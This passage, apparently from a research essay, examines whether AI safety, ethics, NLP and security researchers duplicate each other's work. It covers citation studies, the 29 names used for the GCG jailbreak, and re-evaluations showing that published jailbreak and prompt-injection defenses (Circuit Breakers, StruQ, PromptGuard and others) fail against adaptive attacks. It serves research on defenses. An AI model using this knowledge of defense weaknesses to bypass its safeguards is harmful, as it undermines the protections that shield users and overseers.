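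The researchers scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by all its keyword matches. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. They scored each author the same way across all of that author's papers. Then they drew a network linking co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1%. It was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. Roytburg and Miller conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on one side.

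Roytburg and Miller also report that, of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% work on both safety and ethics, 27% only on safety and 22% only on ethics. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that 83% of the links join people who work on only one of the two. They do not say how they counted the links of authors who work on both.

The three percentages allow a partial reconstruction. Suppose that 100 links cross between safety and ethics. If 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety, there must be about 277 of those, and the same reasoning gives about 214 links within ethics. The overall figure is then

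(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 0.831,

which matches the published one. The same calculation also reproduces, to within a tenth of a percentage point, the overall figures that Roytburg and Miller obtained after removing the 100, 200, 300 and 400 best-connected authors. Apparently they counted only two groups, with no separate one for mixed authors.

They probably assigned each mixed author to the nearer side. If so, 83.1% is the share of links between people who lean the same way, which is a much weaker finding. Leaving mixed authors out would have left no links between the two sides, because a paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would count toward both their scores and make at least one of them mixed.

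The method also produces part of the homophily. Co-authors share at least one paper, which moves both their scores in the same direction. For someone with only two papers, that shared paper can be half the evidence about which side they belong to. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels and found it far above chance. For groups of this size, chance would put about half of all links within a group. But shuffling also removes the resemblance that comes from sharing a paper, so the comparison cannot separate that effect from a real preference for one's own side. A fairer test would classify each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together.

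Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the two fields depends on a few people. They counted how many of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers pass through the authors with the most co-authors. The table compares the result with two kinds of random network, one with the labels shuffled and one with the links rewired at random while keeping each author's number of links the same.

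| Authors | Share of shortest chains | With shuffled labels | With rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The differences are statistically significant, but the differences from the shuffled networks are small. Authors with many collaborators connect almost everyone by short paths, whatever their fields, so most of this concentration would exist even without a divide between safety and ethics.

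The distances between researchers are also ambiguous. Chains of at most five links connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly farther from each other than from safety researchers.

Some separation between safety and ethics is still plausible, but the study contains almost no evidence about security. It covers none of the four main security conferences, though a smaller one on secure and trustworthy machine learning contributed 112 papers. The instructions to the language model excluded work on traditional cybersecurity threats, but the list of safety keywords included "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection". A security researcher who published a jailbreak defense at a machine learning conference would therefore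 count as a safety researcher.

Co-authorship is also an indirect measure of whether ideas spread. Roytburg and Miller preferred it to citations, which they consider noisy, but they acknowledge that it misses influence through reading. FIDES, for instance, takes its labels from Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper, a debt that co-authorship data would not show.

### Competing meanings of "AI security"

Anyone counting links between AI safety and AI security research first has to decide which papers belong to each field. Lin and colleagues propose deciding by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm from a system, and AI security as withstanding deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operation. They contrast this with the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which classes malicious use as a safety problem. That report uses "security" only for resilience to "technical interference",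 such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code.

The two definitions can put the same event in different fields. If someone planning a poisoning tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make the poison, Lin and colleagues would call it a security failure, because the user attacked on purpose. The international report would class it as malicious use, and therefore as a safety matter. If the chatbot gave the same recipe by mistake to a student asking an innocent chemistry question, both definitions would make it a safety failure.

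Researchers who classify papers also differ on what counts as safety research. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences and examine how AI safety research treats racism. None of the 2,182 papers in the safety class named Black communities in its abstract, and only 8.8% used the vocabulary of ethics. The class includes research on "securing highly capable systems", but work on the robustness of narrower models goes into a separate reliability class. Silva and Oduro's results closely agreed with Roytburg and Miller's on which papers were about ethics, but Roytburg and Miller's safety class was wider because it included robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro conclude that the scope of "safety" depends on how it is defined.

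The table shows where two defenses would probably end up under each scheme. It includes a review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, described below.

| Scheme | Protecting a chatbot from jailbreaks | Protecting an image classifier from adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Security | Security |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety | Safety |
| Silva and Oduro | Safety | Reliability |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Safety | Safety |

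Much of what Silva and Oduro count as safety could also be classed as security. Red teaming accounts for 422 papers, adversarial robustness for 127 and safeguards for 124, together 31% of the safety papers. Only 28 are about scheming and deception, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Safety researchers often publish on forums and company websites, so a count of conference papers probably underestimates how much they work on these subjects.

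Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, mapped the vocabulary of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They searched two large databases in November 2023 and added papers that they found by following references from 11 influential works. Then a program drew a map of terms that often appear together in titles and abstracts. The terms formed four clusters:

- people, society and the reasons for wanting safe AI
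- safe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error without doing damage
- supervised learning, mainly classifiers that can cope with noisy data
- adversarial attacks and defenses

The map links words, not people or citations, so the last cluster doesn't establish that there is a security community inside AI safety, though Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take it as a sign that safety researchers increasingly recognize cybersecurity. Researchers who read everything about safe reinforcement learning could still use different words when they write about attacks. The search also required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. A security paper that used only "attack", "evasion" and "detection" could enter the map only through the references, so the map probably leaves out much of the literature that would show whether the two vocabularies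 differ.

Defense papers are too scattered across venues for sorting by conference to work well, though it would avoid the problem of vocabulary. *Landseer* (2026), a study of machine learning defenses, lists the venues of 54 works that it draws on. Three general machine learning conferences published 28 of them, the four main security conferences published seven, and no NLP conference published any. Even on the narrow subject of attacks against models that use tables of data, the 53 papers reviewed in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) come from 46 different venues. Security venues published 14 and AI venues another 14, so someone who followed only one of the two fields would miss almost three-quarters of the papers.

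Researchers also change where they publish. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) finds that established NLP authors shifted venues after 2020, and that the shift was similar for early-career and senior researchers. The most cited authors have stayed with NLP conferences much more than the least cited. A method that identified NLP researchers by their conferences would therefore miss some of them over time, especially the less cited ones.

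### What NLP researchers cite

Citation data is better for NLP than for the other two communities, partly because the field keeps its papers in one free archive. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) studied about 71,500 of these papers, the latest from 2021. About 62% of the works these papers cited were from the previous five years, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. The share of citations to papers at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% by 2021. Singh and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to deep learning and to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

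Growth may partly explain why so many citations go to recent papers. In a field where the total number of papers doubles every five years, half of all papers are less than five years old, so an author who picked references at random would choose one of these half the time.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, extended the data to 2023 and compared NLP with 20 broad fields. In NLP, the average age of citations had fallen by 12.8% from its peak, and in machine learning by 5.5%. Many other fields had also begun to cite newer work, though the change was usually smaller. This finding contradicted a study by Hoa Nguyen and Steffen Eger, who had found no such trend in mathematics or physics and had suggested growth as an explanation.

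To test that explanation, Wahle and colleagues divided the average citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers published. NLP's decline was then 10.4%, and they concluded that growth was not the main cause. But this adjustment does not remove the effect of growth. If a field grows and its researchers keep citing work of the same age, the adjusted age falls, so the formula creates a decline where there was none. The preference for recent papers is real, but its cause is still open.

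A decline in citing older work does not fit the timing of two of the main examples of missing citations in machine learning security. Szegedy's and Goodfellow's groups wrote their papers on adversarial examples, which cite no security research, in 2013 and 2014, when machine learning and NLP authors were still citing older work at close to their highest rates. The two groups who built perplexity filters against jailbreaks in 2023 did not cite ONION, which was only three years old, well within the period that NLP authors cite most.

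The other possibility is that researchers read too little outside their own field. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, examined this with 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 NLP papers and 1.8 million citations to them. They defined a Citation Field Diversity Index,

CFDI = 1 − Σ p_f²,

where p_f is the share of citations that go to field f, and the sum runs over 23 fields such as computer science, linguistics and medicine. The index is the probability that two citations drawn at random go to different fields. If 80% go to computer science and 20% to linguistics, it is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04, or 0.32. If all 23 fields had equal shares, it would be about 0.96.

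Wahle and colleagues' summary reports that the index for NLP fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. It is not entirely clear what these numbers measure, because in the detailed results 0.31 is the value for citations that NLP papers receive, which reflects who reads NLP more than what NLP researchers read. For the citations that NLP papers make, the reported drop is 0.18 between 1980 and 2020. The raw shares are easier to interpret. About 54% of the citations in NLP papers went to computer science in 1990, and about 83% did in 2020. Under the formula, the index can be at most 0.31 when one field has an 83% share. The index therefore clearly fell, although its exact values are uncertain. There seems to be no published value for any year after 2022.

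However, the index was designed to detect a loss of contact with subjects such as linguistics and psychology. It counts all of computer science, including security and most technical work on AI safety, as one field. If a paper on jailbreaks cited a USENIX Security paper instead of an article in a linguistics journal, its score would usually go down, even though its author would be more likely to notice an earlier defense.

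A more relevant figure is the share of NLP's citations that go to other NLP papers, which rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. The rise doesn't make NLP unusually insular, because by 2022 the share had only reached the average for the 23 fields. When NLP was small, there were few NLP papers to cite. The most cited NLP papers of the 2010s also drew on a narrower range of fields than less cited ones, the reverse of earlier decades. Newcomers who learn the field from its best-known papers may therefore see fewer references to other fields than earlier newcomers did.

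### Twenty-nine names for one attack

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) counted attack names. They had a language model read 932 papers on attacks against language models, published between 2023 and mid-2026, and list every specific attack in each. It found 6,366 mentions, with none in 69 of the papers. Software and hand-written rules then merged these mentions into 2,521 groups, each meant to represent one attack.

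Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), Zou's suffix attack from 2023, had the most names, appearing under 29 in 376 papers. AutoDAN, another program for generating jailbreaks, appeared under 11 names in 259 papers. Iyer and colleagues argue that this variety makes papers harder to compare and makes the number of known attacks look larger than it is.

Inconsistent naming is a nuisance, but it is weak evidence of rediscovery. The count treats any difference in wording, including an abbreviation, as a separate name. One author may write "GCG" and another "Greedy Coordinate Gradient", and both may cite Zou's paper correctly. In a rediscovery, the later group does not know of the earlier work, so it cannot cite it.

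Much of the reduction from 6,366 to 2,521 comes from papers that mention the same well-known attacks, so it does not mean that 60% of attacks were duplicates. GCG and AutoDAN alone account for at least 635 mentions, which would shrink to two groups even if everyone had used the same two names.

The audit also recorded whether each paper presented an attack as new. Iyer and colleagues found 76 entries that looked doubtful, for example because several papers claimed the same attack. They reviewed these by hand and removed the label "new" from 33 of them.

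| Reason for the correction | Number |
|---|---|
| The entry was a general category, not a specific attack | 15 |
| The software had listed one attack twice from the same paper | 9 |
| The attack was a rediscovery with no credit to earlier work | 5 |
| Different attacks had the same name | 4 |

The 24 corrections for categories and duplicates appear to be mistakes by the software, although Iyer and colleagues call all 33 corrections "false-novel claims". Only five of the 33 were rediscoveries, compared with 1,133 groups that kept the label.

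Five is a minimum, because the checks mostly caught attacks that two papers had described in similar terms. If researchers reinvented an attack and gave it an unfamiliar name, the software could easily put it in a group of its own and leave it marked as new, so Iyer and colleagues treat 1,133 as an upper limit on the number of new attacks. Their checks are better at finding jingle, where different things share a name. Besides the four name collisions in the table, they found 16 cases in which the software had grouped distinct methods together. That makes 20 apparent cases of jingle and five of jangle, but the method would find more jingle even if jangle were more common.

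The sample also has gaps. It comes from a database kept by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models and has not published its rules for including papers. Iyer and colleagues checked the database against an independent survey and found that it contained only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers the survey cited. In a separate test on 13 papers, the language model found 76 of 85 attacks. The nine it missed were all obscure, and obscure attacks are the ones people are most likely to reinvent without knowing.

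All four authors work for Palo Alto Networks, a computer security vendor that may benefit if customers believe that there are many kinds of attack and that existing tests cover few of them, which is another of the paper's conclusions. But merging names lowers the count of attacks, and the researchers have released their data and code, so others can check the groups. The larger limitation is that they counted only attacks and told the language model to ignore defenses. Nobody seems to have made a similar count of names for defenses.

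### The missing citation study

No published study appears to trace citations between similar defenses across security, NLP and AI safety, though a few come close. *Auto-ART* (2026) follows chains of citations to find who proposed, challenged and refined ideas about testing models against adversarial attacks, but only within that specialty. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defense papers cited in 37 surveys and reviews of AI security, but acknowledges that these may not fully cover safety and alignment. Histories such as Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of interpretability follow two communities closely, but do not measure how often one overlooks the other.

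A direct study could compare how often researchers cite a similar earlier defense from another community with how often they cite one from their own. It might work as follows:

1. **Collect defenses from all three communities.** The works in *Landseer* would be a start, but researchers would have to add papers from NLP conferences, along with forum posts and company reports.
2. **Describe each defense without its name.** The description would state the input, the computation, the threat and the guarantee. Readers who do not know the authors or the venue would then pick out pairs that match.
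3. **Assign authors to communities by their earlier publications.** Many people belong to more than one, so the study should allow several labels and analyze pairs with a shared author separately.
4. **Check whether the later paper cites the earlier one.** If it does not, it may still cite another paper on the same method, which would also show that the authors knew of it.
5. **Repeat this for pairs within a single community.** These pairs should be similar to the others in the age and fame of the earlier paper and in how closely the methods match.

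The last step matters because researchers also overlook work in their own field. Suppose the later paper cites the earlier defense in 20 of 100 pairs that cross communities. If the figure within communities is 25 of 100, the boundary makes little difference. If it is 60 of 100, the gap is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points, assuming the pairs are independent. A few hundred pairs would therefore be enough to detect a large effect, though not a small one.

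The same data could show whether jailbreak papers cite other communities' work on attacks more than their work on defenses. Jain and colleagues cited NLP papers on attacking text classifiers but not the closest NLP papers on defending them. If that is typical, researchers may be learning about other communities mainly through papers on attacks, and a study that counted all citations together would overstate how connected the communities' research on defenses is.

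The study could not rely on final reference lists alone, because authors sometimes add citations in later revisions, as Alon and Kamfonas probably did. Comparing the dated versions of each preprint would catch many of these additions. For the rest, someone would have to ask the authors what they had read, and some, like W. Allen Wallis, might not remember.

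## What the repetition has cost

When research communities overlook each other's work, the likely harms are duplicated effort, delay, false confidence in weak defenses, and confusion among the people who build products. Nobody seems to have measured any of these in money or time. The best evidence is for false confidence, but ignorance of other fields only partly explains even that.

### Duplicated effort and delay

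Some of the duplication probably wasted little time. Andy Zou's group published its suffix attack on chatbots in July 2023, and Alon and Kamfonas posted their perplexity filter in August. Starting from ONION, a 2020 backdoor defense that also used perplexity, might have saved Alon and Kamfonas a few weeks, but they would still have had to test the idea on the new attack. Iyer and colleagues found only five uncredited rediscoveries among published attacks, although they probably missed many more.

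The delay may have been more serious for prompt injection. Simon Willison named the problem in September 2022. CaMeL appeared two and a half years later, and it tracks untrusted data much as Dorothy Denning had proposed in 1976. The real delay was probably shorter, because few language models could use tools in 2022 and such a system would have had little to control at first.

### Three rounds of broken defenses

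The evidence on false confidence comes from researchers who attack other people's defenses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers on protecting image classifiers, all accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. The papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine methods had the same flaw. They made adversarial examples harder for standard attack programs to find but did not eliminate them.

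Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven methods completely, reducing the classifiers' accuracy to between 0% and 9%. They only partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which kept an accuracy of 55%. The two methods without the flaw, both forms of adversarial training, kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

Testing habits then improved quickly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The researchers then chose thirteen recent defenses from three leading machine learning conferences and broke all of them, even though almost every defense paper had already tried an adaptive attack. Twelve of the thirteen defense teams agreed that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

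Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defenses, so they called the problem "methodological rather than technical". They suspected that many researchers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without working out how to adapt it to their own. Papers that break defenses may have encouraged this, because they usually present only the attack that finally worked, not how its designers found it.

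In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did the same for language models. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The table gives the success rates of the new attacks.

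| Approach | Defenses | Success rate of new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
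| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

MetaSecAlign's own paper had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. In the scenarios where they compared people with an automated attack, people succeeded every time and the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison favors people because it counts a success if any participant managed it.

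Most of the papers tested their defenses on old collections of attacks or on general-purpose attack programs. Nasr and colleagues write that "these important lessons seem to have been overlooked" as researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, and they consider testing "strictly worse" than it was a decade earlier. The field seems to have learned one lesson twice. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reported that combining several weak defenses for image classifiers did not make a strong one. Eight years later, Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several stacked filters for language models.

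None of the three teams chose defenses at random, so nobody can infer from their results what share of all published defenses would fail. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three papers and Florian Tramèr co-wrote two, so the papers are not fully independent evidence. The results show what unusually skilled attackers can do, and Nasr and colleagues add that filters can still be useful against less sophisticated ones.

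Another group found a smaller gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged across defenses on one small open model, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. On a second model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The defenses that did best on fixed attacks, including three from the table above, let through up to half of the adaptive ones. Fixed tests therefore seem to overstate how well defenses work, by an amount that depends on the attacker and the model.

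The lesson has spread since 2025, though unevenly. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive testing "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims". But *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most studies of agents still use a fixed attack strategy. It also finds that most do not report how often a defense blocks legitimate actions, which matters because a defense that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also blocks 40% of legitimate actions.

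Some defenses outside the model have done better in adaptive tests. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked the model's answers before the user saw them leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Keeping a known secret out of an answer is probably easier than recognizing every harmful answer, so the result may not carry over to jailbreaks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that fixed attacks on another external defense succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6%. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a fixed one, so either the adaptive attack was weak or the sample was too small to tell the rates apart.

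### Ignorance or a harder problem?

Telling researchers about the earlier failures may not be enough to prevent more of them, because some of the people behind the twelve defenses already knew the history very well. David Wagner co-wrote the 2018 study of broken image defenses and later co-wrote both StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Maksym Andriushchenko co-wrote Circuit Breakers two months after releasing a paper on adaptive jailbreaks.

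Publishing in security venues does not prevent the problem either. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defense published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Changing one character in the test code cut the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 5%. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) looked for common methodological flaws in research on language models, much of it from leading security venues. The papers themselves discussed fewer than 16% of the flaws it found.

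Two position papers from February 2025 offer another explanation, which is that language models are harder to defend and to test. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares jailbreaking with an older, simpler problem, in which an attacker may change each pixel of a cat photograph by at most 8 steps out of 255 and succeeds if the classifier no longer answers "cat". A jailbreak has no such limit, because a model should not give out a bomb recipe however someone asks for it. No formula determines whether an answer is harmful, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. A defense with a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still miss every attack that the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes tests hard to repeat.

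Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that a useful check on attacks no longer works for language models. Researchers could test an attack on an image classifier by removing all limits on how much it could change the image. The attack could then replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so if it still failed, something was wrong with the test. Attack programs for language models often fail even without limits, unless people put a lot of work into them, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the defense is good.

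Researchers may have needed to know which lessons from image classifiers still applied to language models, as well as what those lessons were. Nasr and colleagues write that researchers did carry over one lesson, reliance on automated attacks, and that it worked poorly because skilled people are still better than automated methods at attacking language models. In this respect, language model security resembles traditional computer security more than research on image classifiers.

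Some researchers doubt that the new problem is harder in every way. Some think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misclassifications, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must sometimes answer "guacamole" and sometimes not. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can break a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones. Schwinn and colleagues point out that language models also make a new defense possible, in which a second model checks the meaning of an answer before the user sees it. Carlini conceded in his talk that text might be easier to defend than images because it gives an attacker fewer choices. But he said he could determine within two days whether an image defense worked, and thought nobody could do this for a language model.

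In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues thought that outside researchers were unlikely to re-test language model defenses on the scale seen for images, because the models cost so much to run. Nasr's team did so within eight months, but most of its members worked at large AI companies, so cost may well discourage others.

### Incentives to attack and to test weakly

Researchers may also know how to test a defense properly but have little reason to do it, because a weak test tends to produce an impressive result and a strong one may leave nothing to publish. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, a May 2026 position paper by Youqian Zhang, argues that academic publishing favors attacks. An attack paper needs only one successful break, but a defense paper has to persuade reviewers that a method will hold up against many attacks without making the model much less useful.

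Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 at security venues and 1.12 to 1 at AI venues. Some of the largest AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, had more defense papers than attack papers.

The overall ratio of attack to defense papers depends heavily on which reviews the sample includes. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, or 1.40 to 1. Removing one review of a particular type of attack, which cited 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, lowers the ratio to 1.10. Removing instead a review of defenses with mathematical guarantees raises it to 1.92. Topic may also partly explain the difference between security and AI venues.

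A count of papers also doesn't show why people wrote them. Zhang considers whether a young field needs more attack papers, because researchers have to learn how systems fail before they can protect them, but replies that the gap widened as the field grew. The re-evaluations do fit the incentive explanation. By 2020 reviewers had come to expect an adaptive attack in defense papers, and nearly every one included it, but every defense that Tramèr's group tested failed. Researchers who wanted to publish had a reason to include such an attack but little reason to make it strong.

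### Confusion among practitioners

Companies have a similar divide between people who work on machine learning and people who work on security. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defenses against them. Only one had put a defense in place.

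Several participants had never worked with their company's security team. One said the two teams lived in "two different sets of worlds", and another considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Many did not know who was responsible for protecting a model. Some thought it was the security team's job, whether or not that team knew anything about machine learning.

This separation led to mistakes. An engineer whose company let customers query its models over the internet believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples, but sending queries can be enough. A manager at a bank relied on the usual security measures to protect a model trained on private financial data, although a customer might be able to extract some of that data just by querying the model.

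Names caused at least some of the confusion. A few participants mixed up adversarial machine learning with generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images and other data. This is an example of the jingle fallacy. The interviews contain little other evidence that researchers' competing vocabularies were to blame. Participants complained more about papers they could not follow, tight deadlines, the cost of experts, and the lack of ready-made tools. Some clients would not accept a defense that made a model less accurate, and at a bank even a small loss of accuracy could cost money.

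The imbalance between attacks and defenses may also affect what practitioners know. Of three participants who had studied the subject at university, each could describe at least one threat, but none could describe a specific defense.

Mink and colleagues recruited their participants through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and warn against generalizing from such a small group. Most worked on predictive models for tasks such as sales forecasts, so people who build chatbots and agents today may know more.

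### What repetition is good for

Repetition also has benefits, which should be weighed against its drawbacks. When two groups reach the same conclusion separately, others have more reason to believe it. Schwinn and colleagues write that Rando's group independently identified similar problems, and treat this as support for their own argument. The support is limited because the groups relied on much of the same literature. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote Schwinn's paper, had also worked with Javier Rando on a 2023 paper about the limits of safety training.

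Approaching a problem differently can also improve a method, as when research on privacy led to the first certificate for randomized smoothing. Some safety researchers defended renaming for similar reasons.

Several attempts at a hard problem may be better than one, as Robert Merton argued. If each team has a 30% chance of finding a good defense, the chance that at least one of three independent teams succeeds is 66%. But if all three rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance may be no better than 30%. Seven of the nine defenses that Athalye's group studied had the same flaw, so they were much less varied than their number suggests. If those teams had known more about earlier failures, some might have tried something else.

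Researchers can sometimes keep the benefits without competing. Two members of Nasr's team proposed the 2025 re-evaluation, and three others independently suggested something similar. They worked together, and the paper combined several kinds of automated attack with the contest for human attackers.

### Estimating the time lost to alignment research

Carlini warned alignment researchers that his field had written about 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on a problem that any five-year-old can solve, recognizing a slightly altered picture of a cat. He asked them to "please learn from our mistakes". Researchers in his field knew about many of the failures and still made little progress, so ignoring earlier work does not fully explain those ten years. Accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images improved until about 2020 and then leveled off.

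Wasted effort and delay also have to be counted separately. Suppose ten teams of two people each spend six months on a defense, and a test known from another field would have exposed its flaw after one month. Together the teams waste 100 person-months, but if they work at the same time, they delay the field by at most five months. If nobody could have built a better defense in those months, there is no delay, though the 20 people could have worked on something else.

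Not knowing about the test may explain only part of the waste. If half of the teams knew about it and skipped it because a bad result would have been hard to publish, better literature searches would have saved at most 50 person-months. Searching also takes time, even for teams that find nothing.

Researchers could separate these causes by drawing a random sample of published defenses and recording whether each paper cited the earlier re-evaluations. Attackers who did not know which papers had cited them would then test every defense with the same budget. If the defenses from papers that cited the re-evaluations held up no better than the rest, ignorance would probably not be the main problem. Citations are an imperfect sign of knowledge, so the researchers should also ask each paper's authors what they knew when they designed their tests.

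The estimated length of a period of false confidence also depends on when other researchers corrected the mistake. Circuit Breakers appeared in June 2024, and by July Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler had broken it with three changes to an attack from the original paper. According to *Revisiting JBShield*, their attack succeeded every time on both released models. Anyone who read Schwinn and Geisler's paper could have stopped relying on the defense after a month. Dating the correction to Nasr's re-evaluation in October 2025 would make the period 15 months longer.

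Finally, the lost work has to matter for alignment. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that a decade of research on adversarial robustness has yet to demonstrate much practical impact. It found no documented case of criminals using gradient-based adversarial examples to cause harm in a working product. If that research had little practical value, finishing it sooner would have gained little. Carlini gave alignment researchers a different reason to care about attacks. If a determined attacker cannot make a model misbehave, the model is unlikely to do so by chance, so a good attack can reveal dangers even when nobody intends harm. By this reasoning, a defense that wrongly appears to work wastes the months spent building it and can also hide a failure that alignment researchers needed to find.

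## Shared names and taxonomies

Shared names could prevent some of this waste, because a researcher who knows the standard name for a method can find earlier work on it with one search. People in software security, biology and psychology have tried to agree on names, with mixed results. The naming schemes that lasted had someone to maintain them and gave people a regular reason to use the names.

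### One number for each software flaw

In the late 1990s, each program that checked computer networks for security flaws had its own list of them. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, wanted to combine the results of several such programs at MITRE, a nonprofit that gives the US government technical support. One flaw in a file-sharing system called NFS was "nfs-guess" in one database and "NFS file handle guessing check" in another, and a public warning grouped it with other flaws. A search for NFS flaws gave 20 results in one database and 4 in another, while a scanning program had 13 tests for them, so nobody could easily tell how many separate flaws there were. Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) reports that a flaw in web server software had ten names. Researchers have used even more names, 29, for the GCG jailbreak.

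Mann and Christey proposed a public list, now called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), with only a unique name and a short description for each flaw. They left out even the affected operating system because they had tried to record it for their own tools and could not find a workable level of detail. They also thought every extra field would give people something else to disagree about.

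The list also reduces the work of matching databases. Without it, n databases need

n(n − 1)/2

sets of matches, one for every pair. With it, each database needs only one set, which links it to the list. For 50 databases, that means 50 sets instead of 1,225.

Matching through a list can lose precision, because entries often correspond only roughly. Mann and Christey therefore suggested three relations. Two entries can be equal, one can include the other, or they can "intersect", meaning they share some but not all characteristics. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, but if A intersects B and B intersects C, A and C may have nothing in common.

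This limit matters for machine learning defenses because many similar defenses overlap only partly. For example, a chain of partial overlaps connects the 2004 spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues to latent adversarial training, but those two methods have little in common.

Some security researchers wanted a full classification of flaws first. Mann and Christey answered with an example from chemistry. Antoine Lavoisier and colleagues listed 33 elements in 1787, and Dmitri Mendeleev published the periodic table in 1869. Chemists could use the list for 80 years before they had a good way to organize it, and the list may have helped them find one. In *The nomenclature process in other fields*, posted to the project's mailing list a few months later, mike (1999) agreed that "a taxonomy is more than we want to do", but added that the names had to distinguish similar flaws.

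The first reactions to CVE were lukewarm. Doty (1999), in *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*, quotes Marcus Ranum, whose company sold an intrusion detection program. Ranum did not plan to use CVE without a lot of demand, because his team would have had to add more than 500 items to the list. Ted Doty, who worked for a company with its own large database, complained in a message that Aylward (1999) quotes that users could not browse CVE by type of flaw or level of risk.

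Companies did adopt CVE, however. By January 2006, the program that checked products for CVE compatibility covered more than 230 products and services, according to an email in Shostack's *Happy Birthday, CVE!*. This is good evidence of use, but it doesn't measure how much time the shared numbers saved.

### Who pays for the list

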